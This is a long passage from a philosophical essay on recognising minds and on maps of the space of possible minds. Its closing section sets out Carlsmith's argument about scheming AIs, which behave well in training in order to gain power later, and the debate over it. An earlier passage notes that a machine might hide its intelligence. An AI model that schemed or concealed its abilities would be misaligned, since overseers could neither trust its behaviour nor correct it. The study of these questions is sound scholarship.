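3. We can interpret the sounds only if we take the speaker to share most of our beliefs.
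4. Nothing wholly untranslatable therefore counts as having a language or a scheme of concepts.

Davidson illustrates the second premise with a person who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright. To assert this, the person must intend to present himself as believing exactly that, and it is hard to see how we could attribute so specific a belief to anyone whose words we could not translate.

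To see why the third premise is plausible, suppose a visitor makes the same sound whenever it starts to rain. If we guess that the sound means "it's raining", we assume that the visitor notices the rain and believes roughly what we would about it. If the visitor might be wrong about nearly everything, the sound could just as well mean that the sun is shining, and further observation would not help us choose. Philosophers call this assumption of broad agreement the *principle of charity*. Davidson holds that we cannot interpret anyone without it, and that we can identify a speaker's mistakes only against a background of shared beliefs.

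One might argue step by step that there could be a language we can't translate. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but small differences add up along the way until we can't translate Plutonian ourselves. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were *translating* Plutonian. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had translated them correctly.

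This is a good reply to someone who claims to have found a language we cannot translate. It does less to show that no such language could exist, because Plutonians might understand one another perfectly well while we had no way of finding out. Davidson considers a shorter argument, that any evidence that we could not interpret an activity would also be evidence that the activity was not speech. He finds this unsatisfactory because it comes close to decreeing that a language must be translatable into a familiar one. His longer argument attacks the picture behind conceptual relativism, in which different schemes organise the same neutral, uninterpreted experience. He thinks nobody can make that picture intelligible. Even so, our inability to make sense of a being's having a language doesn't obviously show that it has none.

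Davidson was writing about languages and concepts, and his argument extends to intelligence only if intelligence requires beliefs of the kind that people express in sentences. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, it does not. When an octopus unscrews a jar to reach a crab, we can see that it has solved a problem, although there is nothing to translate.

A weaker version of Davidson's point does apply to recognising intelligence. We count the open jar as a success because we assume the octopus noticed the crab and wanted to eat it. If we had no idea what a creature could perceive or what it was after, we could not tell its achievements from accidents. Recognising intelligence therefore requires some interpretation, but a few correct guesses about a creature's goals and senses may be enough.

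### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), accusing Davidson of a form of idealism, the family of views on which reality depends in some way on minds. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* spells out the thesis Nagel had in mind: necessarily, if a thing exists, then someone who counts as one of us could conceive that it exists. To count as "one of us" is to have mental capacities neither much greater nor much less than Nagel's own.

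Nagel asks us to consider people with the permanent mental age of nine. They can talk, plan and argue, but they will never understand the general theory of relativity. Now suppose that everyone in the world were like this. One philosopher among them might suggest that there were truths none of them could ever grasp, and another might object that this made no sense. We know the first would be right, and Nagel argues that we may be in the same position relative to some possible beings, or to some truths. A review of the book in The New York Review of Books similarly suggests that we may be unable to grasp a more advanced physics, just as a dog cannot understand calculus.

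In *Nagel on Conceivability*, Edward (2021) argues that Nagel has not made a convincing case against the thesis. He offers an alternative case, which he argues gives us reason to doubt that Davidson is an idealist of this kind.

The example of the nine-year-olds does not refute Davidson's conclusion about total failure of translation. People with a mental age of nine could understand most of what we say about dinner, dogs and the weather, and would be baffled only when we turned to relativity. They would therefore share many beliefs with us and could translate much of our language, and Davidson treats such *partial* failures separately. Nagel makes it very plausible that a mind could be partly beyond us, perhaps in its most important thoughts, while we still recognised it as a mind.

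Nagel would have to repeat the step to reach a mind wholly beyond us. There might be beings who stood above us as we stand above the nine-year-olds, others who stood above them, and so on until the overlap with us was too small to notice. This is the same route as the one from English to Plutonian, but Nagel needs us to admit only that the beings at the far end are possible, not that we could recognise them. Davidson's question about how we could recognise a translation does not show that they are impossible, just as a dog's failure to recognise algebra is not evidence about whether mathematicians think. However, the nine-year-olds are evidence only for the first step. Each further step is an extrapolation, and it becomes less clear what we mean by "mind" as the resemblance to any mind we know disappears.

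### Wittgenstein's lion

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. Just before this, he describes travellers who may master the language of a country with entirely strange traditions and still fail to understand its people. On a common reading, words have their meaning within a way of life, and a lion's way of life is too different from ours for its words to make sense to us.

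This worry differs from Davidson's because the lion does talk. We might translate each of its words well and still not see why anyone would say such things. But a lion is not a very good example, because it gets hungry and tired, looks after its young and fights its rivals. If it told us it was hungry, we would know what it meant and probably what it would do next. The remark is easier to defend as a claim about degree. The less we share of a creature's needs, senses and habits, the less we learn from its statements, however accurate the translation.

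If we understand others by sharing a life with them, spending time with strange creatures should help us understand them too. Murray Shanahan, a researcher in cognitive robotics, holds that we can come to understand strange minds in this way. We would live and work alongside such a being, find out what it responded to, and gradually learn how to talk about its mind.

Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, calls his outlook "very Wittgensteinian", at least about consciousness. He wants to examine how we use the word "conscious", and he questions the assumption that there must always be a hidden fact about whether a thing is conscious. He is more willing to define intelligence, and his definition is similar to Legg and Hutter's. We can therefore accept his advice to seek encounters without believing that whether a being is *intelligent* depends on how we end up talking about it.

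The study of honeybees shows what encounter can achieve. Bees returning from food perform a waggling run on the comb, and for a long time nobody knew why. In the 1940s the zoologist Karl von Frisch set out dishes of sugar water in known places and watched the dances that followed. He found that the angle of the run from the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun, and that a longer run indicates food further away. Bees differ greatly from humans, but both live in a world that contains food, distance and the sun, so Frisch could work out the signals by checking them against things he too could observe. His method fits Davidson's account of interpretation quite well, although a waggle dance is far short of a language.

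Such encounters depend on two creatures being able to perceive some of the same things and acting at roughly similar speeds. Frisch could also move the dishes and see how the bees' dances changed. A human researcher studying a distant star would have nothing to move, and would not live to read a reply that took ten thousand years to arrive.

### Minds beyond understanding and minds beyond detection

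Some minds are strange only because nobody has understood them yet. Octopuses are probably in this group, and present language models may be too, though researchers are now asking whether some of the models' internal representations can be translated into human terms at all. Davidson's argument gives no reason to think we can't understand such minds, since he denies only that a language could be *wholly* untranslatable. Frisch's success with bees supports Shanahan's hope, and Wittgenstein's remark is best read here as a warning that accurate translation may not be enough for understanding. Block and Maudlin add a reason to study how these systems work as well as what they do.

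We might also detect a mind that we could never understand. Suppose a signal from space contained a list of very large numbers, each followed by its prime factors. Finding the factors of such numbers is extremely difficult by any method we know, but checking them takes only multiplication. We could confirm that the answers were correct without knowing how the sender found them. If we then sent problems of our own from many fields and always received correct solutions, we would have strong evidence of a general ability to solve problems. Each correct solution would make a stored table a less plausible explanation, for the reason given earlier, and imitation of human work could not explain solutions that no human had found.

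Such a sender might have thoughts as far beyond us as relativity is beyond Nagel's nine-year-olds. Davidson could reply that we had already understood a good deal, including numbers, multiplication and the idea of an answer. He would be right, and this suggests that anything we detect as a mind will always be partly intelligible to us, though the part we understand need not be large or important. A sender uninterested in problems we could check would be much harder to recognise.

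A mind could also escape detection altogether, for example if it does not show its abilities. Block observes that an intelligent machine might believe that acting intelligently was not in its interest, and that a paralysed person can think without being able to respond. These examples show that intelligent behaviour is not necessary for intelligence, just as the table shows that it is not sufficient. Examining the mind's internal processing might still reveal it, but only to someone who already had a reason to look and knew what to look for.

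Other minds might be active all the time without our noticing. If a being took a century over each thought, we could mistake it for part of the landscape. Efficient communication is also hard to distinguish from noise. Compression shortens a message by removing its regularities, so a nearly perfectly compressed message looks almost random to anyone who cannot decode it. People who search for alien signals by looking for patterns might therefore miss the most efficiently encoded ones.

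Davidson's argument explains why we could have no evidence that such noise was a language, and if his conclusion is right, noise that is untranslatable in principle is not a language. Nagel would say that our lack of evidence doesn't affect whether the speakers exist. Nagel seems to have the better case, but it shows only that such speakers are possible and gives us no reason to believe in any particular hidden mind. Even the thesis Nagel attributes to Davidson, read literally, allows for such minds, because readers of the last two paragraphs have conceived *that* these minds might exist without conceiving what they think.

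What we can detect also depends on our instruments. Most bat calls are too high-pitched for people to hear. In 1938 Donald Griffin, then a student at Harvard, took some bats to a physicist who had built a detector for ultrasonic sound, and they found that the apparently silent animals were making a lot of noise.

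## Maps of the space of possible minds

In a 1984 paper, the British philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman proposed that researchers survey how systems differ instead of asking which things have minds. Ball (2022) reports in *The Book of Minds* that Sloman wanted to abandon the idea of "one major boundary between things with and without minds". Adults differ from infants, and people differ from chimpanzees, dogs and mice. Even identical computers behave differently when they run different programs.

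Sloman called his paper "The structure of the space of possible minds". The *space of possible minds*, or *mindspace*, is the set of all minds that could exist, arranged by how they differ. Shanahan takes it to include the minds of animals, aliens and machines, as well as minds that could have evolved but never did.

Sloman expected the space of possible minds to have many discontinuities and "not two but many extremes", rather than a smooth gradient from thermostats to humans. Some differences in design do not come in degrees. For example, a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold. Adding a second device that monitors the thermostat and lowers its target when everyone is out lets the system adjust its own control, which no fine-tuning of the first device would achieve. Sloman (2008) remarks in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* that evolution met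 the need for such layers of control millions of years ago, in a wide variety of organisms.

Sloman's survey would begin with what different minds can do and then look for the mechanisms that explain it. Sloman also separates *niche space*, the range of requirements minds have to meet, from *design space*, the range of designs that might meet them. A bat and a swallow both have to catch insects in flight, but the bat has to do it in the dark, so echolocation suits the bat and sharp eyesight suits the swallow. A single score for catching insects would hide this difference, so Sloman wants comparisons that describe strengths and weaknesses under various conditions, as a good consumer report does.

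Sloman's approach gives no rule for deciding which differences to record. He told Ball that other researchers had largely ignored his thinking. Ball disagrees, because several leading AI researchers say Sloman's paper had a catalytic effect, but he grants that the mapping has scarcely begun. Later maps by other people are much simpler than the one Sloman had in mind.

### Nested circles and numbered programs

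Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, described a map of nested regions (quoted in Yampolskiy 2014, *The Universe of Minds*). A tiny circle in one corner contains all humans, and a larger but still tiny circle around it contains all biological life. The rest of the huge map is the space of *minds-in-general*. The whole map sits inside the even larger space of *optimisation processes*, which includes natural selection, a process that produces complex machinery without having a mind. Yudkowsky's drawing of mindspace also has regions for transhuman minds, which are enhanced versions of ours, and for posthuman minds, which are further from ours.

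Yudkowsky's map has no axes. It shows which kinds of mind include which others, but not how any two of them differ, and nothing in it determines how large the human circle should be. An octopus, a slime mould and, if we take the description literally, a daisy all belong outside the human circle and inside the circle of life. The map therefore doesn't help with the borderline cases that Sloman wanted to study.

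Yampolskiy argues that if materialism is true, accurate software simulations of human and animal minds are possible. On that basis, he treats every mind as a program that would show intelligence if it ran in a suitable body, physical or virtual. A program is a string of binary digits, which also represents a whole number, so every mind has its own number.

To prove that there are infinitely many minds, Yampolskiy imagines a mind whose favourite number is N. He copies it, changes the number to N + 1, and repeats the step for ever. Another of his proofs creates an endless series of ever slower minds by adding a delay of one nanosecond after every step of a mind's computation, then two nanoseconds, and so on.

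Some materialists dispute the first step, denying that a simulation of a thinking brain would itself think. Even if we grant it, the proof counts two minds as different when one prefers 7, the other prefers 8 and they agree about everything else, so an infinity of such minds need not contain much variety. The numbering doesn't put similar minds together either, because changing one digit can turn a working program into nonsense. Rice's theorem also rules out any method of telling which numbers encode minds that works for all programs, so Yampolskiy suggests imposing an arbitrary time limit on the check.

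Yampolskiy also argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it could never fully understand a mind with many more. This argument would support the possibility of the incomprehensible beings that Nagel imagined, but it would also imply that we can't fully understand a mechanical counter with enough digits to have more possible states than a human brain. Anyone who can count understands such a counter, because we can understand a system by grasping the rule it follows, without having a separate thought for each of its states.

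Yampolskiy supplements the numbering with a more useful classification of minds by origin, initial knowledge, embodiment, abilities and goals. He also quotes Ivan Havel, who imagined a space with a separate axis for every conceivable ability. Some axes would have numerical scales, some would only record better or worse, and some would only record yes or no. Such a space would include every ability, but nobody could draw it, and someone would still have to decide where one ability ends and another begins. Kevin Kelly instead lists possible minds in no particular order on his blog, The Technium. He assumes that every design involves trade-offs, so that no mind does everything best.

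### Shanahan's plane and the octopus

Shanahan's map of possible minds has two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) places a brick in the corner where both are lowest. *Conscious exotica* are conscious beings extremely different from any life on Earth. Shanahan leaves the region with very low human-likeness but high capacity for consciousness empty and calls it the *void of inscrutability*.

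Shanahan leaves this region empty because of how he thinks words like "conscious" get their meaning. People learned to use them in dealing with one another in a shared world, and later extended them to animals whose purposes they could make out. He thinks the word doesn't apply to something that behaves in ways as complex as a human society but that nobody can make any sense of. Many of us would say instead that it might be conscious for all we know. Shanahan puts it beside the brick, even though the two would be far apart on an axis for complexity.

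The argument resembles Davidson's argument about untranslatable languages, and Nagel's supporters could raise the same objection to it, that our failure to make sense of a being does not settle what the being is like. Two people who agreed about every observable fact could therefore draw this part of the map differently. Shanahan calls the diagram "obviously philosophically problematic" and says its purpose is purely rhetorical.

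The single axis for consciousness is also doubtful, for a reason Shanahan gave in 2018. Aspects of consciousness that occur together in humans might occur separately in a machine, which could be aware of its surroundings but have no emotions and be unable to suffer. It would have no single position on the axis until someone decided how much each aspect counts. Researchers who reduce intelligence to one scale face the same problem.

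In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan's (2024) test for including something strange is whether we could *engineer an encounter* with it. He imagines astronauts finding a featureless white cube on the Moon. Scientists discover that the heat inside it is the trace of a computation that simulates a small world with an agent moving about in it. Engineers then find a way to put an object of their own into that world and control it from outside. They still don't know whether the agent is conscious, but they can now interact with it and observe what it does.

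The octopus is a good test of these maps because its ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, and most of its neurons are in its arms. Shanahan considers it only mildly exotic. In 2022 the UK Parliament passed a law that recognises octopuses and their relatives as sentient. The scientists who advised the government had chosen eight behavioural and neurological criteria for sentience, and had high confidence that octopuses meet seven of them. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who spent ten years watching octopuses in the sea, has no real doubt that they are conscious. He cites their attention to new things, their apparent moods, and their habit of throwing objects at one another. Nicholas Humphrey disagrees because he thinks octopuses are not natural psychologists and do not regard each other as selves.

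Shanahan's plane can show how this evidence moved the octopus towards greater capacity for consciousness, but it shows little of what makes the animal unusual. An octopus can open a jar, as a human can, but its nervous system is very different from ours, and the plane has to combine these facts on a single axis of human-likeness. Sloman's approach is better at describing the difference. An octopus's arm has no joints to limit how it can bend, so controlling every movement from a central brain would be very hard. Much of the control is in the arms themselves, and on Sloman's approach this is a design that meets a requirement humans do not have.

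### Three cognition spaces and their gaps

Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) draw three separate maps in *Cognition spaces*. They treat cognition as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information, so even a single cell can have it to some degree.

| Space | Main contents | Axes |
|---|---|---|
| Basal | Cells, slime moulds, simple organisms without neurons, and living machines built from cells | Spatial complexity, computational complexity, role of development |
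| Neural | Animals with neurons, insect colonies, robots and AI programs | Agency, interaction between agents, computational complexity |
| Human–AI | People paired with artificial systems | Complexity of the AI, degree of human control, depth of exchange |

These spaces have no metric, meaning no rule for the distance between two points. Solé and colleagues state that they place systems in the basal space only relative to one another, and the axes of the other two spaces have no agreed units either. The maps therefore can't be used to show that an octopus is twice as far from a human as a crow is. The size of an empty region is also meaningless, since stretching an axis would enlarge it. The choice of axes is not quite settled either. In the human–AI space, one axis is human control in the text but the complexity of the human's cognition in the diagram's caption.

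All three spaces have crowded regions and empty ones. Solé and colleagues attribute the gaps to evolutionary history, physical limits and limits of design. They do not think the gaps in the basal space represent impossible forms of cognition. Evolution used a narrow set of designs that were available, saved energy and suited particular ways of life, while laboratories tend to build what their equipment and familiar materials allow.

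In the neural space, artificial systems combine a great deal of computation with little agency. Solé and colleagues define *agency* as a system's capacity to regulate its interactions with its environment to keep itself in existence. Formally, they measure how strongly a system's expected distance from destruction depends on how it chooses its actions. A wild mouse has high agency because it would soon starve or be killed by a cat if it chose its actions at random. A chess program has little agency because it continues to exist whether it wins or loses.

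This explains the gap quite well, but it also implies that agency depends on circumstances. A cat has more agency when it has to hunt than when someone feeds it every day. An engineer could also raise a program's agency without making it cleverer, for instance by shutting it down for good unless it earned enough to pay for its computer time. So at least part of the gap comes from how people choose to run machines rather than from limits on what machines can do.

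In the human–AI space, the region that combines complex machines with rich conversation was largely empty until large language models were developed. A gap in a map of possible minds may therefore mean only that nobody has yet built a system that belongs there.

Researchers would have to try to fill the gaps to tell the three explanations apart. Engineers can build what evolution happened to miss, but not what physics forbids. A gap could also exist because the mapmakers left out systems that belong there. Mendeleev could predict the approximate properties of undiscovered elements from the elements around the gaps in his periodic table. Aeon's *How a periodic table of animal intelligence could help* describes a proposal by the philosopher of science Marta Halina for a similar table of intelligence, partly to root out anthropocentrism. The cognition spaces do not yet allow predictions like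 Mendeleev's, because their positions are only rough comparisons.

### How a slime mould finds a short path

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a giant single cell that spreads out as a network of tubes. It has no neurons. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and his colleagues let one fill a small maze and then put food at two points. Over several hours the mould withdrew from the dead ends and the longer routes, leaving a thick tube along a short path between the food sources.

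Solé and colleagues describe the flow by an equation. Each tube has a length L and a conductivity D, which is higher for wider tubes, and carries a flow Q. The energy lost in the whole network is

½ Σ (L / D) · Q²

where the sum runs over all the tubes. As much fluid has to leave each junction as enters it, except where there is a source or a drain. Subject to that condition, the fluid divides among the tubes in the way that loses the least energy, just as electric current does in a network of resistors.

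If two equally wide tubes connect the same two pieces of food and one is twice as long as the other, two thirds of the fluid will flow through the short tube and one third through the long one. But tubes widen when their flow is strong and shrink when it is weak. If each tube's conductivity adjusts in proportion to the flow it has just carried, the ratio between the two flows doubles with each adjustment, from 2:1 to 4:1 and so on. After ten adjustments it is 2,048:1, and the long tube has practically disappeared. Minimising energy loss in tubes of fixed width would have left a third of the fluid in the long tube, so the changes in width select the short path, without any part of the mould comparing the two lengths.

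Researchers disagree about whether to call this cognition. Some think cognition comes in degrees and find its ingredients, such as feedback, memory and adaptive regulation, throughout the living world. Others think it requires particular structures or abilities, such as a nervous system or symbol manipulation, and warn that a looser definition would include any self-organising system. In a river, for example, the channel that carries the most water gets deeper and draws water away from the others, but few people would say the river is solving a problem.

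Someone who thinks the mould computes can reply that it uses its tubes to feed itself, whereas a river gains nothing from its channel. They might add that the width of a tube reflects past flow and affects later flow, which comes close to a *representation*, an internal state that tracks some feature of the world and that the system uses in its computation. But the same is true of the depth of a riverbed, so anyone who says that the mould computes and the river does not has to explain the difference.

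Solé and colleagues deny that the mould computes the answer internally in any representational sense. They call the result *hybrid cognition* because it combines the mould's growth with a maze that a human designed. The description is accurate, but a rat in a maze also depends on walls that a human built, so the difference must be in what the animal retains. A rat that has learned a maze can use that knowledge when it starts from a new place, and the flow equation alone gives no reason to expect this of the mould.

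Researchers in the field of *diverse intelligence* treat such disputes as experimental questions. They apply the methods of behavioural science to an unfamiliar system to see whether they are useful, and have had some success with the slime mould. In 2016 David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour reported that moulds which had learned to ignore a harmless but unpleasant salt could pass on this learned response to untrained moulds by fusing with them. The finding is better evidence of memory than the maze is, because the mould's past changes how it responds to the same salt. Sloman's survey could include all of this, along with the mould's lack of neurons, without anyone having to decide whether the mould has a mind.

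### Ways of differing that no animal shows

Evolution has produced very different nervous systems, but every animal has one body and one continuous life. Artificial minds need not be limited in these ways, and Yudkowsky (2002) argued that minds-in-general could have several basic advantages over evolved ones. They could differ from animals in at least six ways:

- Someone could copy an artificial mind exactly, memories included. Yampolskiy points out that the copies would start to diverge at once, as twins do, because they would have different experiences.
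- Someone could pause it in the middle of a thought and resume it a year later. Shanahan observes that a language model can stop between one word and the next, for any length of time, without any effect on what it goes on to write. A cook who stopped like that would find that the pan had boiled over.
- It could run at very different speeds on different hardware. If it ran a thousand times faster than a person, it would have nearly three years of thinking time in one of our days.
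- Two minds could merge, or someone could edit one mind and restore the original if the result was bad. With present chatbots, people can already do this to the record of a conversation and have a model continue from the altered version.
- Several minds could share a memory or repair one another. Catriona Kennedy built software in which several monitoring programs watch a computer system and also watch each other, and any of them can restore the damaged code of another. Sloman remarks that humans could make such a pact only if telepathy were possible.
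- It might have no single body. In the film *Her*, a man discovers that the artificial companion he loves is talking to 8,316 other people at the same moment, and is in love with hundreds of them.

Some living things come close to a few of these. A flatworm cut in half can grow into two worms, and the tiny animals called tardigrades can dry out for years and then revive. Slime moulds, which are not animals, fuse and separate quite easily. But no animal can make an exact copy of what it has learned or go back to an earlier state of its own mind.

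None of the maps was designed to show these differences. Shanahan's plane would put a mind and its thousand copies at a single point. The neural space has axes for agency and interaction, and Solé and colleagues mention copying, pausing and resetting as reasons why artificial systems have so little agency. But each point in that space still stands for one system or one group, and someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a single system or group.

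### Counting minds that divide and merge

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Strange Intelligence*, considers future AI systems that are persons, with moral rights equal to ours, but live in radically different ways. His thought experiments include "fission-fusion monsters", which can divide and merge at will. He argues that they pose a problem for any ethics based on individual rights, because such an ethics assumes stable, countable persons.

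Voting is a simple illustration. Suppose such a person divides into a thousand on the morning of an election and the thousand merge again at night. If each has a vote, anyone who can divide can win elections. If they share one vote, we deny an equal vote to 999 beings who can each think, plan and suffer. That may seem fair for copies that exist for a day, but much less fair for copies that stay apart for twenty years and have different friends and opinions by the end. A law could set a minimum period of separation, but any period would be arbitrary, and a person who could choose when to divide and merge could also choose whether to meet the minimum.

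Punishment and death raise similar problems. If one of the thousand commits a murder and then merges with the others, a prison sentence for the merged person also punishes 999 who were innocent. It is also unclear whether merging kills anyone. Perhaps nobody has died if the merged person remembers all thousand lives in full, but that is harder to believe if only a short summary of each remains.

An ethics that adds up everyone's welfare does not entirely avoid these problems, even though it need not say where one person ends and another begins. If a thousand exact copies enjoy the same afternoon in exactly the same way, we still have to decide whether that is a thousand pleasant afternoons or one. Yampolskiy mentions a speculation by Bostrom that there could even be a fraction of a mind, such as 0.3 of one. Schwitzgebel pairs his monsters with an older difficulty for this kind of ethics,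 the *utility monster*, which gets so much benefit from harming others that harming them increases the total.

Shanahan would question whether there is always a right number. When a chatbot uses the word "I", he suggests, the word might refer to the underlying model, to the process running on the company's computers, or to the part of that process engaged in one conversation. People can switch between these meanings as the context requires, and he thinks it is a mistake to assume we must choose one. Switching works well enough in conversation, but anyone compiling an electoral register would have to settle on a number.

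Lawmakers might decide by convention how many persons to count, as they already do for companies, which also divide and merge. Regulators often treat several firms with the same owner as one, so that the owner can't evade a limit by splitting the business. This doesn't wrong the firms, because only the people behind them have interests of their own. But if each of Schwitzgebel's divided persons can suffer, a convention that counts a thousand of them as one may wrong the other 999.

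## What the size of the space of possible minds does and does not prove

Several writers have drawn conclusions about minds from the number of possible ones. The best-known example is Yudkowsky's essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, which warns against generalising about AI. Yudkowsky calls the question of what AIs will be like a trick question, because two AI designs might be less similar to each other than a human is to a petunia. He thinks the word "AI" is about as informative as a single word for everything that isn't a duck.

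### The trillion-bit argument

Yudkowsky considers only minds whose design fits in a trillion bits or fewer. There are 2^1,000,000,000,000 ways to set a trillion bits, a number with about 301 billion digits. Each one could be a counterexample to a claim about all these minds, such as "every intelligent being gets bored", or an example that confirms a claim that at least one mind has some property. He concludes that we should resist saying that all minds do something, or that none do.

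If each design had an independent chance of only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of being an exception to some rule, the expected number of exceptions would still have about 301 billion digits. So the fact that we have never met an exception among humans and animals is very weak evidence for a rule about all minds. Yudkowsky thinks people usually arrive at such rules by imagining what they would do in another mind's place.

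But the chances are often not independent, because one good reason can cover every case. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. This holds for all the designs on Yudkowsky's list, however many there are. A claim that some design exists can also be false, even when the number of possible designs is huge. If someone tosses a coin two trillion times, it is practically certain that no design of a trillion bits contains the full record. The argument therefore supports only caution about universal claims that nobody has given a general reason for.

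The size of the space also doesn't show what kind of mind someone is likely to build next. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, but almost every new pack comes in the manufacturer's order because a machine puts it there. The number of possible orders gives the probability of each one only if somebody has shuffled the pack thoroughly. Companies don't pick AI designs at random either. They use a few similar methods and train on much of the same text, so the next AI systems may be very alike even if the range of possible systems is wide. Yudkowsky himself advises asking what a particular mind's makeup would cause it to do.

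### What "most possible minds" means

To say what *most* possible minds are like, we need a *measure*, a rule that assigns each group of minds its share of the whole. With a finite number of minds we could count, but Yampolskiy's numbered list of minds is infinite, and under the standard axioms of probability the items on an infinite list cannot all be equally likely. Kerkvliet and Meester (2014) explain why in *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers*. The probabilities must add up to 1. If every whole number had the same probability above zero, the total would exceed 1, and if every number had probability zero, the total would be zero.

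The mathematician Bruno de Finetti suggested relaxing the axioms so that probabilities need to add up only for finitely many groups at a time. We can then use *natural density*: take the first n numbers, find what fraction of them are even, and see where the fraction settles as n grows. It settles at a half. But this depends on the order of the list. Arrange the same numbers two odd, one even:

1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, …

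Every whole number still appears exactly once, and the fraction of even numbers now settles at a third.

Some fractions never settle on a single value, even when numbers are counted in the usual order. The share of numbers that begin with the digit 1 is 11 per cent up to 99, about 56 per cent up to 199, and back to 11 per cent up to 999. Kerkvliet and Meester found a rule that gives many such groups a single value (about 30 per cent in this case), but their rule also depends on the usual order. Minds have no natural order like that of the whole numbers, because they are numbered using a programming language, and a different language would put them in a different order.

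Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, claim that most possible minds are more intelligent than human minds. They treat possible minds as the set of all possible cognitive algorithms, and point out that human minds can perform only a limited number of these. This supports only the much weaker conclusion that nearly all possible minds are different from ours, because a mind could run an algorithm that no human can and still be less intelligent than a human.

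Their word "majority" also lacks a definite meaning until they choose a measure. Yampolskiy's trick of changing a mind's favourite number yields infinitely many minds cleverer than us, but it also yields infinitely many duller ones. We can list them two dull, one clever, or the other way round. (Deciding which minds are cleverer may also take a choice of weights.)

Going back to a limit of a trillion bits makes the list finite, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a mind's program uses only the first million bits of its string. That mind appears once for every way of filling in the remaining bits. A mind whose program needs a thousand more bits appears about 10³⁰¹ times less often. Counting every string equally therefore heavily favours simple minds, much as Legg and Hutter's weights favour simple environments. What counts as simple again depends on the programming language.

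It isn't clear whether the simple minds would be clever. Yampolskiy notes that a mind with infinite computing power could solve any problem by brute force, and a program that tries every possibility can be very short. On a real computer, the same program would make little progress on a difficult problem. So even with the list cut off and the language fixed, whether the claim is true might depend on how much time we allow.

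### Counting the goals an AI might have

A dispute about AI safety turns on the same question. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, asks whether an AI might behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He calls such an AI a *schemer*. One argument in the report runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to scheme, because good behaviour in training would protect its chance to pursue the goal afterwards.
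2. An AI that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers with high reward than non-schemers with high reward.
4. Other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith relies more on a looser version of the argument. He says there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves real weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this is not especially principled. Overall, he estimated a probability of about 25 per cent that using the usual methods to train a somewhat better-than-human model on long and varied real-world tasks would produce a schemer.

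Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the argument counts possibilities while ignoring what training favours. They construct a parallel argument with a false conclusion. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign each pair an answer. Nearly all of those that fit the 992 examples give wrong answers almost everywhere else. Counting would lead us to expect a network that had memorised its examples and couldn't add, but trained networks learn to add new numbers.

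Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad solutions. By rewarding networks for failing on new cases, the experimenters produced ones that were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on anything else. Ordinary training found a network that was right 98.5 per cent of the time, although many of the bad ones were close by.

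Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any. The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random straight line across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is undefined until we specify how to choose the line. It is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

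In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, a defender of counting gives a good reply to the example of addition, pointing out that simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's internal numbers than complicated ones do. If we count settings instead of functions, we should expect networks to generalise. Defenders think this weighted count still favours goals we don't want, because those goals are the majority on every reasonable measure they can think of. A critic in the same discussion asks what the counting then adds to the argument. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. When some possibilities are much more probable than others, we learn very little from counting them.

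Another defender argues that scheming differs from failing to add. A network that has only memorised its examples fails on new sums, but a capable schemer gives the right answers throughout training whatever its goals, so good performance in training does not narrow down what those goals are. This is the stronger reply, but it assumes an AI that can already plan and deceive. Deception also takes extra computation, because a schemer has to work out both what is true and what to pretend, and training may favour networks that don't need it. The defender accepts this as evidence against scheming, but thinks it might be extremely weak.

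Both sides can learn from an experiment that came up in the discussion. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to go right, and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed this. Many strange rules would also have fitted the new examples, but the program learned the intended one. However, it was far too simple to scheme, so the result doesn't show what training would do to a system that could scheme.

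A commenter on the 2026 post defends the counting argument by saying that we may not know the right way to describe the possible goals, but friendly goals are rare under almost any description. The post's author calls this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and answers with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs. Yet plenty of intelligent animals have legs, because natural selection favours legs in many ways of life. The author grants that counting gives some evidence, but less evidence the further the count is from how people actually train these systems.

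That seems right. The number of bad goals is a reason not to assume that an AI will have a good one by luck, but it does not establish how strongly training selects for good ones. The failure of the counting argument also does not make scheming improbable. Belrose and Pope suggest a probability of 0.1 per cent or less, which they can support only with further claims about training. One is that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply at a subtle sign that it could escape. Researchers can test that claim, and its relevance does not depend on the number of possible goals.

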